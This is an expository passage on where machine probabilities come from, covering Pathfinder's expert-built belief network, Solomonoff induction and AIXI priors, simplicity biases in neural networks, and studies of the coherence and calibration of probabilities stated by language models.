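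The first probabilistic version assumed that features are independent once the disease is known. This is often false. In some diseases, abundant follicles make it much more likely that the spaces between them are damaged. The second version used a belief network, a diagram in which an arrow from one feature to another means that the probability of the second may depend on the first. Heckerman and Nathwani (1991) report in *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* that the network held 74,854 probabilities. Nathwani had to supply only 13,736 of them, and the program computed the rest. Building the second version took about 85 hours, compared with 48 for the first.

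To test both versions, a community pathologist entered the features of 53 difficult cases that other doctors had referred to Nathwani. For each case, Nathwani looked at the features and the two sets of probabilities, without knowing which version had produced which, and answered the question "how accurately does the distribution reflect your beliefs?" on a scale from 0 to 10. The second version scored about one point higher on average.

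Heckerman and Nathwani also compared diagnoses, using the probabilities Nathwani himself gave for each list of features as the standard. The best diagnosis by the first version's probabilities matched the best by his in 47 of the 53 cases, and the second version's matched in 50. They measured the harm from the mismatches in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death. The second version's average loss was 16 micromorts. Its improvement over the first was worth about $6,000 a case to a patient who, like Nathwani, would pay $20 to avoid a micromort.

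They concluded that the second version was at least as accurate as Nathwani, but the test supports only the narrower claim that its diagnoses were usually the ones he would have made from the same list. It cannot show whether he was right. They did not use the true disease as the standard because non-specialists misread so many features that their errors hid any difference between the versions. But testing how well a program reproduces one person's beliefs is the natural test only if the program is supposed to contain those beliefs. Someone who thinks that the evidence fixes the probabilities would also want to know how close Nathwani's were to the correct ones.

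One detail of the project suggests that people do not always have settled probabilities for others to collect. In five cases, the second version did better because Nathwani gave better figures when the team broke a question into parts. At first he estimated the colour of a certain kind of cell for each disease. Later he estimated which cells would be present in each disease, then their colour given which cells they were. A coherent person would get the same result both ways, but Nathwani did not, so it is unclear which figures were his real beliefs before anyone asked.

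He had also said that certain clusters of cells never appear in most diseases. While testing an early version of the system, he saw small numbers of them in diseases where he had ruled them out. He watched for them for a year and then gave new probabilities. A personalist can say that he learned from new evidence. But Bayes's rule cannot raise a probability of zero, so he must have changed his starting opinion, which Levi thought people are permitted to do.

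The team thought the choice of treatment should depend on the patient's own attitude to the risks. The diagnosis Pathfinder would recommend changed with that attitude, so they did not let it recommend one. They saw no similar objection to using Nathwani's probabilities for every patient. Pathologists used a commercial version of Pathfinder, Intellipath, in practice and in training.

### Counting possible worlds

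Halpern later helped develop an answer to his own question about where the numbers should come from. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* (Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) sets out the random-worlds method, which computes a degree of belief from a knowledge base alone, so no expert has to supply a prior. A knowledge base lists everything the reasoner knows in a formal language, and can include statistics, particular facts and rules of thumb such as "birds typically fly".

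A possible world is one way of making each statement in the language true or false of a given number of individuals. The method treats all worlds as equally probable, throws out those that contradict the knowledge base, and finds the fraction of the remaining worlds in which the conclusion is true. Since the number of individuals is usually unknown, the method takes the limit of this fraction as that number grows.

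Suppose the knowledge base states that 80 percent of patients with jaundice have hepatitis, and that Eric has jaundice. If there are five such patients, four have hepatitis, and Eric is equally likely to be any of the five. He has hepatitis in four fifths of the worlds, so the degree of belief is 0.80, and the result is the same with more patients. Bacchus and colleagues proved that the method also gives priority to statistics about narrower classes and is unaffected by irrelevant facts in many cases. Kyburg had needed special rules to get these results. When the language describes only properties of individuals, not relations between them, the results are closely tied to maximum entropy, because nearly all worlds have proportions close to those with the greatest entropy.

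Two people with the same knowledge base must get the same answer, so the method looks like a procedure for computing probabilities in the weak sense. But two people who know the same things can get different answers if they describe them in different words. If the only colour word is "white", an object we know nothing else about is white with probability 1/2. If we add "red" and "blue" and define "not white" as one or the other, the probability falls to 1/3. Bacchus and colleagues considered this a serious problem. One reply they gave was that a choice of vocabulary may carry information, an argument Jon Williamson had used to defend maximum entropy. They also reported a proof by Halpern and Daphne Koller that essentially no interesting method of reasoning beyond deduction can be independent of how we represent the problem.

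The method also has difficulty learning from samples. Suppose 90 percent of the birds in a sample fly, and Tweety is a bird outside it. If this information is written down in the obvious way, the method still gives a probability of 1/2 that Tweety flies. Ruth and Omar, treating their coin the same way, would learn nothing about the eleventh toss from the first ten. A variant of the method assumes that birds have some unknown tendency to fly and that every value of it is equally likely at first, which is Ruth's prior for the coin. This variant does learn from samples, but too readily. Given that all giraffes are tall, it implies that almost everything is tall. Bacchus and colleagues hoped that better ways of representing the knowledge would help, but someone would have to choose those representations too.

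### When two experts disagree

Pathfinder's designers avoided having to choose between conflicting expert probabilities by consulting a single main expert. Suppose they had asked two experts how often a feature appears in disease A, and one had answered 0.8 and the other 0.4. Both agree that the feature appears in disease B with probability 0.2, that A and B were equally likely beforehand, and that no other disease is possible. When a pathologist sees the feature, the first expert's figures give disease A a probability of 0.80 and the second's give 0.67. If treatment is worth its risks only when the probability of disease A is above 0.70, whether the patient is treated depends on which expert the programmers consulted.

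If the probabilities are subjective only in the weak sense, the designers should first ask what each expert has seen. The second expert may have worked at a hospital where patients come in earlier, before the feature has developed. In that case, each figure may be right relative to that expert's evidence, and the experts should pool what they know. If they have studied the same slides and read the same papers, either at least one has misjudged the evidence, or the evidence does not determine a number and both have been too precise. Either way, there is a mistake for the designers to look for, even if they don't know how to find it.

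In the strong sense, perhaps neither expert is mistaken. The program can contain the first expert's beliefs or the second's, and its users should know which, just as patients know which doctor they are seeing. Averaging does not avoid this choice, because it produces probabilities that neither expert holds. Averaging their figures for the feature gives disease A a probability of 0.75, while averaging their conclusions gives 0.73. A personalist can still prefer the expert who predicted past cases better, since Savage's theory allows people to learn whom to trust.

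The problem may have been smaller in lymph-node disease than this example suggests. Heckerman and colleagues cite a study of almost 9,000 cases of malignant lymphoma in which specialists agreed with one another but changed general pathologists' diagnoses of certain diseases in as many as 65 percent of cases. Any specialist's probabilities might therefore be a great improvement for a general pathologist. But specialists who name the same disease may still give it different probabilities, and those probabilities matter when the patient has to decide whether to begin chemotherapy or wait.

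Given records of enough cases, both experts would eventually come close to the same probability, and Heckerman and colleagues expected systems to update their probabilities as data arrived. This works for common features of common diseases. But if an expert gives a finding a probability of one in a million, a hospital is unlikely ever to collect enough slides to check it.

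## Starting probabilities in machines that learn

A learning program can use records of cases instead of an expert's figures, as Cheeseman wanted, but the records alone do not determine what it should expect in a new case. Suppose a program has to learn a rule that labels each of eight kinds of mushroom as edible or poisonous, so that there are 256 possible rules. Once the program has the labels of five kinds, eight rules still fit. For each of the other three kinds, four of those rules label it edible and four label it poisonous. If the program starts by treating all the rules as equally probable, it learns nothing about the other three kinds from the five labels.

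David Wolpert proved more generally in 1996 that every learner gets half of the unseen cases right on average over all possible rules with two labels. People often conclude from such results, called no-free-lunch theorems, that no general-purpose learner can exist. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) objects that Wolpert's theorem assumes a uniform prior, which makes the known cases irrelevant to the unknown ones. Wittgenstein's truth tables ruled out learning from ten coin tosses for the same reason. A uniform prior over rules is one of many possible priors, and it is a poor choice for a world with patterns.

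Another version of the theorem does not use a prior. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that for every learner there is a task which it will probably do badly but another learner would do perfectly. A designer therefore has to favour some patterns over others. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, compares this with the view of Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage that a prior expresses assumptions which suit some circumstances and not others. But advocates of one proposal think it avoids this limitation.

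### Shorter programs count more

Ray Solomonoff, who founded the mathematical theory behind the proposal, published it in 1964. It grew out of Carnap's search for a logic of probability, but used computer programs where Carnap had used sentences. Write the data as a string of 0s and 1s, *x*, and take a universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program that any other computer can run. Solomonoff's prior probability for *x* is

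M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

where the sum covers every program *p* whose output begins with *x*, and the length is in bits. To avoid counting a program twice, we leave out any that would still produce *x* without its last few bits. The probability that the next bit is 1 is then M(x followed by 1) / M(x).

Suppose the data so far are eight 1s, and that only three programs on some very simple machine produce them (a real universal machine has infinitely many):

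| Program | Length | Contribution to M(x) | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print 1 forever | 5 bits | 32/1,024 | 1 |
| Print eight 1s, then 0 forever | 9 bits | 2/1,024 | 0 |
| Print eight 1s, then alternate 0 and 1 | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0 |

M(x) is 35/1,024, and the probability that the next bit is 1 is 32/35, or about 0.91. All three programs fit the data perfectly, but the shortest has much more weight than the others.

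*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) derives this preference for short programs from indifference. If each string of ten bits is treated as a program, and all are equally probable, each has probability 1/1,024. The five-bit program ignores whatever follows it, so the 32 strings that begin with it all do the same thing. Only two strings begin with the nine-bit program. Shorter programs are more probable because more strings begin with them.

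This seems to be what Keynes had hoped for. Two people who use the same machine and the same data must get the same probability, and nobody's opinion goes into it. Rathmanner and Hutter call the prior "completely objective". Solomonoff's method also predicts well. If some program produces the whole sequence, the probabilities that the method gives to wrong bits add up to at most about 0.69 times the length in bits of the shortest such program, even if the sequence never ends. For a program of 100 bits, the total is at most about 69.

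The prior also handles general laws better than Ruth's does. After 1,000 heads in a row, Ruth gives heads on the next toss a probability of 0.999, but she gives only about 0.001 to the first million tosses all being heads. Solomonoff's prior gives "always heads" a positive probability from the start, and that probability approaches 1 as the heads continue. Oddly, the prior makes a tail on the next toss more probable after 1,000,000 heads than after 982,093, because a shorter program can specify the rounder number.

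Keynes thought that evidence often does not determine a numerical probability, so he might not have welcomed a method that assigns one to every string. Because some programs stop printing, the probabilities of 0 and 1 as the next digit can also add up to less than 1, and a coherent person has to rescale them before betting.

### A hundred bits

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) contrasts a "natural" machine with a "gruesome" one, which recalls Goodman's grue emeralds. On a gruesome machine, the program that switches from 1s to 0s might take five bits, while the program that prints 1 forever might take nine. If the table used those lengths, the probability that the next bit is 1 would fall from 0.91 to 0.06.

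The standard reply is the invariance theorem. Suppose Ruth and Omar use different universal machines. Because Omar's is universal, some program of *c* bits translates everything written for Ruth's machine, so any of her programs will run on his with *c* extra bits in front. It follows that for every string *x*,

M_Omar(x) ≥ 2^(−c) × M_Ruth(x).

The same holds in the other direction, using the length of a translator from his machine to hers, so the two priors never differ by more than a constant factor, however much data there is. The convergence theorems therefore apply, and Ruth and Omar can each be almost sure that they will eventually agree.

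But the constant can be enormous. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text, and 2^100 is about 1.3 × 10^30. Suppose that on Ruth's machine "always heads" takes 10 bits and "heads for a thousand tosses, then tails" takes 30. She then considers "always heads" about a million times as probable. If the translators are 100 bits long, "always heads" could take 110 bits on Omar's machine and the switch to tails only 10, so he would consider the switch 2^100 times as probable. A thousand heads don't change these odds, because both hypotheses predict them. If these are the only two hypotheses that matter, Ruth is then nearly certain that the next toss will be heads, and Omar that it will be tails.

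Data can overcome such a factor when the hypotheses make different predictions. A hundred heads in a row are 2^100 times as probable with a coin that always lands heads as with a fair one. Rathmanner and Hutter accept that the choice of machine matters for short sequences, and suggest starting the sequence with all existing scientific knowledge. This helps when the old data are relevant to the question, but no record that ends today can distinguish "always heads" from "heads until tomorrow". Sterkenburg adds that if we pick a string first and then choose the machines, the ratio between the probabilities they give it "can be literally anything".

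Some people have therefore looked for a natural machine. Rathmanner and Hutter propose counting a machine as natural if a short program translates between it and an agreed reference machine, but they admit that there is no agreed reference machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests settling on a "Schelling point", an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. Everyone could still write programs in their favourite language and translate them. Settling on a Schelling point would produce agreement, but it would not show that the evidence favours the chosen machine.

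Solomonoff seems to have stopped looking for an objective machine. According to *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015), he found one but dismissed it because it contained no prior information, and he considered subjectivity "a desirable and necessary feature" of his theory. On that view, the choice of machine expresses what its user already knows. Keynes could accept both Ruth's and Omar's machines if they reflect different experience, but if they reflect only different tastes in programming languages, Solomonoff's position is closer to Savage's.

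### Agents that never find out

The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of universal prior can affect prediction, but Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that an agent, which acts as well as predicts, has no such protection. They studied AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined in 2000. AIXI uses a universal prior over all the computable ways its surroundings might respond to it, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

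Leike and Hutter proved that, for any fixed behavior a program could carry out, such as doing nothing, some universal machine makes AIXI behave that way as long as it expects even a small reward from doing so. The machine gives most of its weight to a trap, a world that is normal while the agent does nothing but never rewards it again once it does anything else. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the trap has a probability of 0.99, any other action has an expected reward of at most 0.01, even if it would really bring the highest reward possible. AIXI therefore does nothing unless the expected reward for doing nothing falls to about 0.01. The trap looks exactly like a normal world while AIXI does nothing, so the trap's probability stays at 0.99.

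Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. The machine that produces one need not be especially strange. With a threshold of 0.01, ordinary programs need only about seven extra bits to run on the bad machine. Limiting the length of translators in both directions might exclude some bad machines, but it would again require an agreed reference machine.

They also constructed an "indifference prior" for an agent with a limited lifetime. Under this prior, the agent expects the same observations during its lifetime whatever it does, so every way of behaving is equally good by its own probabilities.

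These results undermine earlier claims for AIXI. Hutter and Shane Legg had measured an agent's intelligence by the reward it can expect across all computable worlds, with simpler worlds counting more. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure and the agent use the same machine. With a dogmatic prior, however, its score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure that uses a different machine, and on some measures an agent that does nothing scores almost as well as possible. AIXI was also known to be Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every world and better in some. Leike and Hutter proved that every agent is Pareto optimal, because for any way of behaving there is a world that rewards it and punishes the alternatives. They concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory", dependent on the choice of machine.

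The results are also a problem for personalists who reply that evidence will remove differences between priors. Ruth and Omar see the coin land whatever they believe about it. If they had to pay to watch, someone who was sure that watching was a waste of money wouldn't watch, and so would never learn otherwise. One remedy is to make the agent explore more than its own probabilities justify, but it must then take actions that it expects to lead to losses or danger.

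The existence of bad universal priors shows that being universal is not enough to make a prior correct. It does not prove that no universal prior is correct, and Leike and Hutter regard their bad machines as unnatural.

### Patterns that a computable method misses

No computer can calculate M(x) exactly, although programs can approximate it. Sterkenburg explains why this matters with an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam first used against Carnap. For any prediction method that a computer can carry out, a computer can also produce a sequence that the method never learns to predict. The computer builds this sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the method gives a probability of at most one half.

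Ruth's method shows how simple such a sequence can be. At first she gives heads and tails 0.50 each. If the coin lands heads, she gives heads 0.67, and if it then lands tails, she returns to 0.50 each. If we always choose the result she gives the lower probability, and heads whenever there is a tie, the coin alternates between heads and tails forever. Ruth's method counts heads and tails but ignores their order, so she never gives the result that comes next more than 0.50. Omar does no better. A cleverer program would detect the alternation, but the same recipe would produce another sequence that defeats it.

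Neth argues that this leaves defenders of Solomonoff's prior with a dilemma, because their replies to two objections conflict. They answer the complaint that the prior depends on the machine by saying that all such priors converge, and the complaint that nobody can compute it by saying that people can use approximations. But two computable approximations may give zero probability to different sequences, and then they are not guaranteed to converge. More evidence could even drive them apart, as in Nielsen and Stewart's theorem about polarization.

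*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) applies the idea to the text-predicting programs behind today's chatbots. But Sterkenburg points out that any computable method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's for some choice of machine. So we have to examine a learning program to find out which patterns it favours.

### What neural networks favour

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable values, called parameters. Training changes them gradually until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Modern networks often have more parameters than examples, so they could fit the examples in a vast number of ways, most of them useless for new cases. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) investigated why training tends to find the useful ones.

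They used a problem small enough to analyse, in which a network labels each of the 128 possible strings of seven bits as 0 or 1. Each complete set of labels is called a function, and there are 2^128 of them, or about 3 × 10^38. To find the network's prior, they set its parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured a function's complexity by how far a standard compression method could shorten its list of labels. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose.

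They then trained networks on 64 of the strings and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit each training set, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than guessing. The networks did much better than that when the correct function was simple, but badly when it was very complex.

To check that the preference for simplicity was responsible, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by drawing the initial parameters from a wider range. These networks made many more errors on simple functions. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average one, but that was not enough to offset the number of complex functions. Each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions, so complex functions are more probable in total unless each bit also halves the probability of each function. In the more successful networks, the fall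 in probability nearly cancelled the growth in number.

These networks also behave approximately like Bayesian learners. Mingard and colleagues updated the prior on the training examples by Bayes's rule, compared the resulting posterior with how often training led to each function, and found a close match. An earlier comparison they cite found similar results for many other networks and datasets. But a trained network is only one draw from the posterior. When they trained the same kind of network a thousand times on the same examples, from different random starting parameters, the resulting networks computed many different functions. Two networks with the same prior and evidence can therefore make different predictions, which two Bayesians could not do.

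Goldblum and colleagues found a preference for simplicity in language models too. They generated number sequences from short arithmetical formulas. For example, multiplying each position, counting from zero, by the position plus two gives 0, 3, 8, 15. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, gave exponentially lower probabilities to sequences that needed longer formulas. Untrained versions of the older GPT-2, with random parameters, also favoured simple, repetitive strings, so training text may not be the only source of the preference. In another test, networks designed for images did well on tables of data, such as airline delays, after the researchers rearranged the tables as pictures.

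### One prior, or one that suits our world?

Goldblum and colleagues argue that the no-free-lunch theorems should not deter anyone from building general-purpose learners, because real data are far more compressible than the uniform prior implies. This is a good answer to Wolpert's theorem, but it relies on a fact about the world. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that their successful networks, their less successful ones and random guessing would all do equally badly when averaged over all possible functions.

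The evidence therefore supports a prior that suits our world, not one that reason alone requires. It also doesn't single out one prior, since networks of different designs work well and Mingard and colleagues got similar results with other measures of complexity. This suggests that a broad family of priors is good enough for many tasks, whereas Keynes's view requires exactly one wherever it yields a number at all. Sterkenburg finds the match between the networks' biases and real data interesting, but sees little point in treating those biases as a stand-in for "the" universal prior. He would rather ask which kinds of data they suit.

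A Keynesian could reply that the successes and failures of past networks are evidence too, and that two ideal designers who knew all of them would choose the same network for the next task. But the designers would have to judge how strongly success on old tasks supports success on a new one, which requires a prior. If one of them expected the world to be simple until tomorrow and complicated afterwards, the whole record would fit that expectation.

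Savage's account does not quite fit these networks either, because a prior in his sense is somebody's opinion, and nobody held the priors in Mingard and colleagues' networks before the experiment. The designers chose the number of layers and the range of the initial parameters, but Mingard and colleagues needed 100 million random trials to find out what prior those choices produced.

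## What a probability stated by a language model means

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text. Mingard and colleagues found the prior of their small networks by drawing 100 million random versions of them. A language model is too large for that, but anyone can ask it for a probability in plain words. People now do this for elections, share prices and diagnoses, and to find out how far to trust the model's own answers. A doctor told by a model that a patient has a 30 percent chance of kidney disease will want to know what the number measures and what would make it wrong.

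### Three different numbers

Researchers can get a probability from a language model in more than one way. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) uses the example of whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. A researcher can ask the model how confident it is that he did, and it might answer 75 percent. She can ask a hundred times who directed the film and count how often the model answers Fincher. Or she can ask whether the statement that he directed it is true or false, and look up the probability the model gives to "True" as the next word.

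These numbers need not match. A model writes by drawing each word at random according to its next-word probabilities, and the user can adjust the draw with a setting called temperature. At temperature *T*, the chance of drawing a word is proportional to p^(1/T), where *p* is its probability at temperature 1. Suppose that at temperature 1 "yes" has a probability of 0.75 and "no" has 0.25. At temperature 0.5, the model draws "yes" 90 percent of the time, and at temperature 2 only 63 percent. How often a model gives an answer when asked repeatedly therefore depends partly on the temperature the user chooses. Keeling and Street think temperature 1 is the least arbitrary choice, because developers typically train models at that setting, but they know of no mechanism that would make the frequency of an answer match the model's confidence in it.

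A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, whereas a degree of belief applies to a proposition. "Yes", "sure" and "absolutely" all affirm the same proposition, so a researcher can add up their probabilities. But "probably" is also a possible next word, and it is unclear how to combine a probability of 0.70 for "yes" with one of 0.12 for "probably". A probability that the model states in its answer avoids this problem, but that figure is drawn at random and might have been different.

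### Who or what holds the belief

Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to language models usually mean it literally. They think it plausible that models have degrees of belief, but consider the evidence inconclusive. Researchers can train a second network to predict whether a statement is true from a model's internal activity, with better than chance accuracy. This shows that the model carries information about truth, but not that it has a degree of confidence in each statement.

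Keeling and Street take a degree of belief to be a mental state that helps to cause behaviour. Savage required less, since anyone whose choices satisfy his postulates has a probability function, whatever goes on inside them. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested something close to Savage's condition. They took 500 cases from each of three fields: screening for kidney disease, finding the culprit in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked each model 16 questions about every case. Some called for a probability, and others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet.

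Smolin and Wilder then checked whether a single number for each case, inferred from some of the answers, predicted the others. It ordered the other answers correctly roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time for the most capable models, but much less often for weak ones. In the best models, one stated probability predicted the decisions over 90 percent as well as all the other answers combined. A stated probability can therefore be a good guide to what a model will do, which is most of what Savage asked of a degree of belief.

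Smolin and Wilder leave open whether there is a mental state behind the number. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* defends the extreme view that a model's words mean nothing, but allows that people can still acquire true beliefs from them. That might be enough for the doctor, who uses a thermometer without expecting it to have beliefs. Critics of the word "belief" can also set the standard too high. Jessica (2026) recounts in *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* how the speaker answered one such critic by saying that it isn't clear people's beliefs are consistent either. Nathwani's figures for Pathfinder, for example, were inconsistent.

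It is also unclear who the believer would be. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, giving a probability each time. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case came from the line of reasoning the model happened to follow. Two conversations with the same model can therefore produce different probabilities from the same evidence, like those of Ruth and Omar.

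### Testing for coherence

If probability is subjective in the strong sense, coherence is the only rational test of a set of probabilities, and researchers can apply it without waiting to see what happens. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked four models, including GPT-4, about 24 pairs of events, such as whether a day in England would be rainy and whether it would be cold. They then combined the answers in sums that should equal zero, such as the probability of rain, plus the probability of cold without rain, minus the probability of rain or cold. The models' sums often differed from zero, in much the same pattern as people's, though larger models came closer to zero.

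Zhu and Griffiths suggest that a model behaves as if it mixed a prior into each answer separately. Suppose the three underlying probabilities are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7. The model treats each as the result of ten observations, then adds one imaginary yes and one imaginary no, as Ruth did with her coin. Its answers are then 0.33, 0.42 and 0.67, and the first two add up to 0.75, which is 0.08 more than the third. The probabilities of a claim and its denial still add up to 1 after the same adjustment, because 0.3 becomes 0.33 and 0.7 becomes 0.67. Zhu and Griffiths concede that their data do not clearly separate this explanation from one based on random noise.

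*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applied ten checks to forecasts of real events. A model failed a check if its answers were at least as inconsistent as giving 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its denial. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the check on claims and denials for 58 percent of questions from prediction markets and 52 percent of questions based on news articles. But it failed almost as often, 56 and 53 percent of the time, when the second question only reworded the first. Much of the inconsistency may therefore have come from changes in wording in general rather than negation.

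Some later models do much better on this check. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, found that GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its denial almost always added up to 1, though it sometimes rated "A and B" as more probable than one of the two alone. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested Jev, a model that answers questions with a probability instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model. They used 160 short texts, each with three possible labels, and asked separately whether each label applied and whether it did not:

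| System | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Claim and denial both above or both below one half |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 7% |
| Qwen, stated probability | 0.122 | 12% |
| Qwen, next-word probability | 0.293 | 42% |

Both Qwen rows come from the same network, so some of the incoherence comes from how researchers extract the probability. Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average.

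Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used the Dutch book to measure incoherence in the probabilities that language models state. They gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a share, asked 14 separate questions about the next day's return, and calculated the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee. It ranged from 0.2 cents for every dollar staked against GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. One model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 to the two combined, instead of their sum, 0.7833.

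When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions at once, its answers were almost perfectly coherent, so it could make the numbers fit when it produced them together. When they asked the questions separately, irrelevant remarks such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made its answers less coherent. The worst remark increased the guaranteed profit from betting against the model about tenfold.

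A harder test uses something the model has to infer, such as whether a news source is careful. Suppose the source is careful with probability 0.7, and its report is true with probability 0.9 if it is careful and 0.4 if careless. The probability that the report is true must then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.75. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven recent models short records, such as a source's past reports, and asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the figures implied by its other answers by only 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro were substantially incoherent, even after Potash allowed for the effects of wording.

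The best models are therefore close to meeting Savage's standard on questions like these. But a program that answers 50 percent to every question also passes the check on claims and denials. Paleka and colleagues found that more coherent models tended to forecast better. Yet when they adjusted one model's forecasts to make them coherent, their accuracy did not reliably improve.

### Testing against the evidence

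If the evidence fixes the probability, a model's answer can be coherent and still wrong. Potash could calculate the correct answer for every item, so his experiment tests this too. All seven models were essentially exact on the simpler items that stated every figure. But about two thirds of the items described the evidence only in words, such as "most sources are careful", and some of the others required several steps. Over the whole test, GPT-6.1 Sol's average error was large enough to turn a true 50 percent into about 58.

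Potash counts any difference from the probability he used to generate an item as an error. Keynes might not, because "most sources are careful" does not support one exact number. The models agreed when the records determined the answer, as the weak sense requires. When the records did not determine it, two models that gave different answers might both have been too precise.

Wording is a clearer problem, since rephrasing a question adds no evidence. Keynes could excuse two brokers for quoting different prices, but not a broker whose price depends on how the client phrases the request. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, asked a Qwen model for the same facts in two wordings, 16 times each. The share of answers that agreed changed by 0.16 on average.

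Models also differ in how much they change their probabilities in response to evidence. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) gave models news sources and market prices for the events they had to forecast. GPT-5 and Grok 4 stayed fairly close to the market, while others, such as Llama 4 Scout, gave extreme probabilities less readily. This resembles the difference between Ruth's two imaginary tosses and Omar's twenty. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that recent news sometimes made forecasts worse, for instance because a model relied on rumours. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models apply Bayes's rule inaccurately, even in simple cases, when they answer without first reasoning step by step.

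### Calibration and the single forecast

A model's probabilities are usually tested for calibration. A model is calibrated if things it gives a 70 percent probability happen 70 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, want calibration to become a standard part of benchmark reports. Matta and colleagues found that the Qwen model stated near-certainty on 1,500 factual questions whether it was right or wrong. The share of repeated answers was much better calibrated, with a typical error of 0.25 compared with at least 0.70 for the other two numbers. But it was incoherent, because on 31 percent of two-step questions it was higher for the whole question than for the second step alone with the answer to the first step supplied.

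Even perfect calibration does not show that a particular forecast was right. Suppose half the days in a town are cloudy, and it rains on 60 percent of cloudy days and never on clear ones, so it rains on 30 percent of all days. One program gives rain a probability of 0.30 every day. Another gives it 0.60 on cloudy days and 0 on clear ones. Both programs are perfectly calibrated, yet they give different probabilities for the same day.

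The second program has a lower average squared penalty than the first, 0.12 against 0.21, because it takes the clouds into account. But a third program that also uses a barometer might also be calibrated and give 0.90 for Tuesday. Calibration does not settle which class of days to use for Tuesday, which is the same problem Kyburg had with Sam's evenings.

A bad result does not show that a forecast was wrong either. *ForecastGym* (2026) sorts forecasts by whether the evidence pointed towards what later happened. GPT-5.6 Terra's average squared penalty was 0.13 when the evidence pointed towards the outcome and 0.39 when it pointed the other way, while someone who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25. Keynes would expect this, because a rational belief can be false. But bad luck is only part of the explanation. The models did about as well as the market when the evidence pointed the right way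 and worse than the market when it did not, so traders probably knew something the models didn't or judged the evidence better.

### When models agree

A user who distrusts one model may ask several. In the weak sense, good reasoners with the same evidence should agree, but agreement among models does not show that they have found the right number, because they also agree when they are wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, whereas the usual figure for human forecasters is between 0.1 and 0.3.

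This correlation is hard to interpret. Two ideal believers with the same evidence would make identical forecasts, so their errors would correlate perfectly. Human forecasters may differ more because they know different things. Questions with settled answers are more revealing, because unpredictable events can't explain the errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 91 percent. At least one model was right on 98 percent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models share more of their errors than weak ones do.

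Models may share mistakes because they learned from much the same text. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) names this as one possible cause of the correlated errors it found in numerical estimates, but peculiar questions or mistakes in the answer key could also produce them. If shared text is the cause, agreement among three models is weaker evidence that they are right than agreement among three independent sources would be.

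A Keynesian could count the training text as part of a model's evidence. Two models given the same news article would then have the same evidence only if they had also been trained on the same text, in which case their agreement would be unsurprising. But nobody could state all of that evidence. Savage raised the same objection to treating a person's knowledge as a list of propositions.

### A record that someone can check

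A user who takes the 30 percent probability of kidney disease to be subjective in the strong sense can ask whether it is consistent with the system's other probabilities and how well its past probabilities predicted what happened. She also needs to know which version of the model produced it, and with what prompt wording and settings, because a different conversation might have produced a different opinion. Li and colleagues advise against combining probabilities from different kinds of question in one decision. If she takes the 30 percent to be subjective in the weak sense, she can also ask what evidence the system used and why that evidence supports 30 percent instead of 15 or 60.

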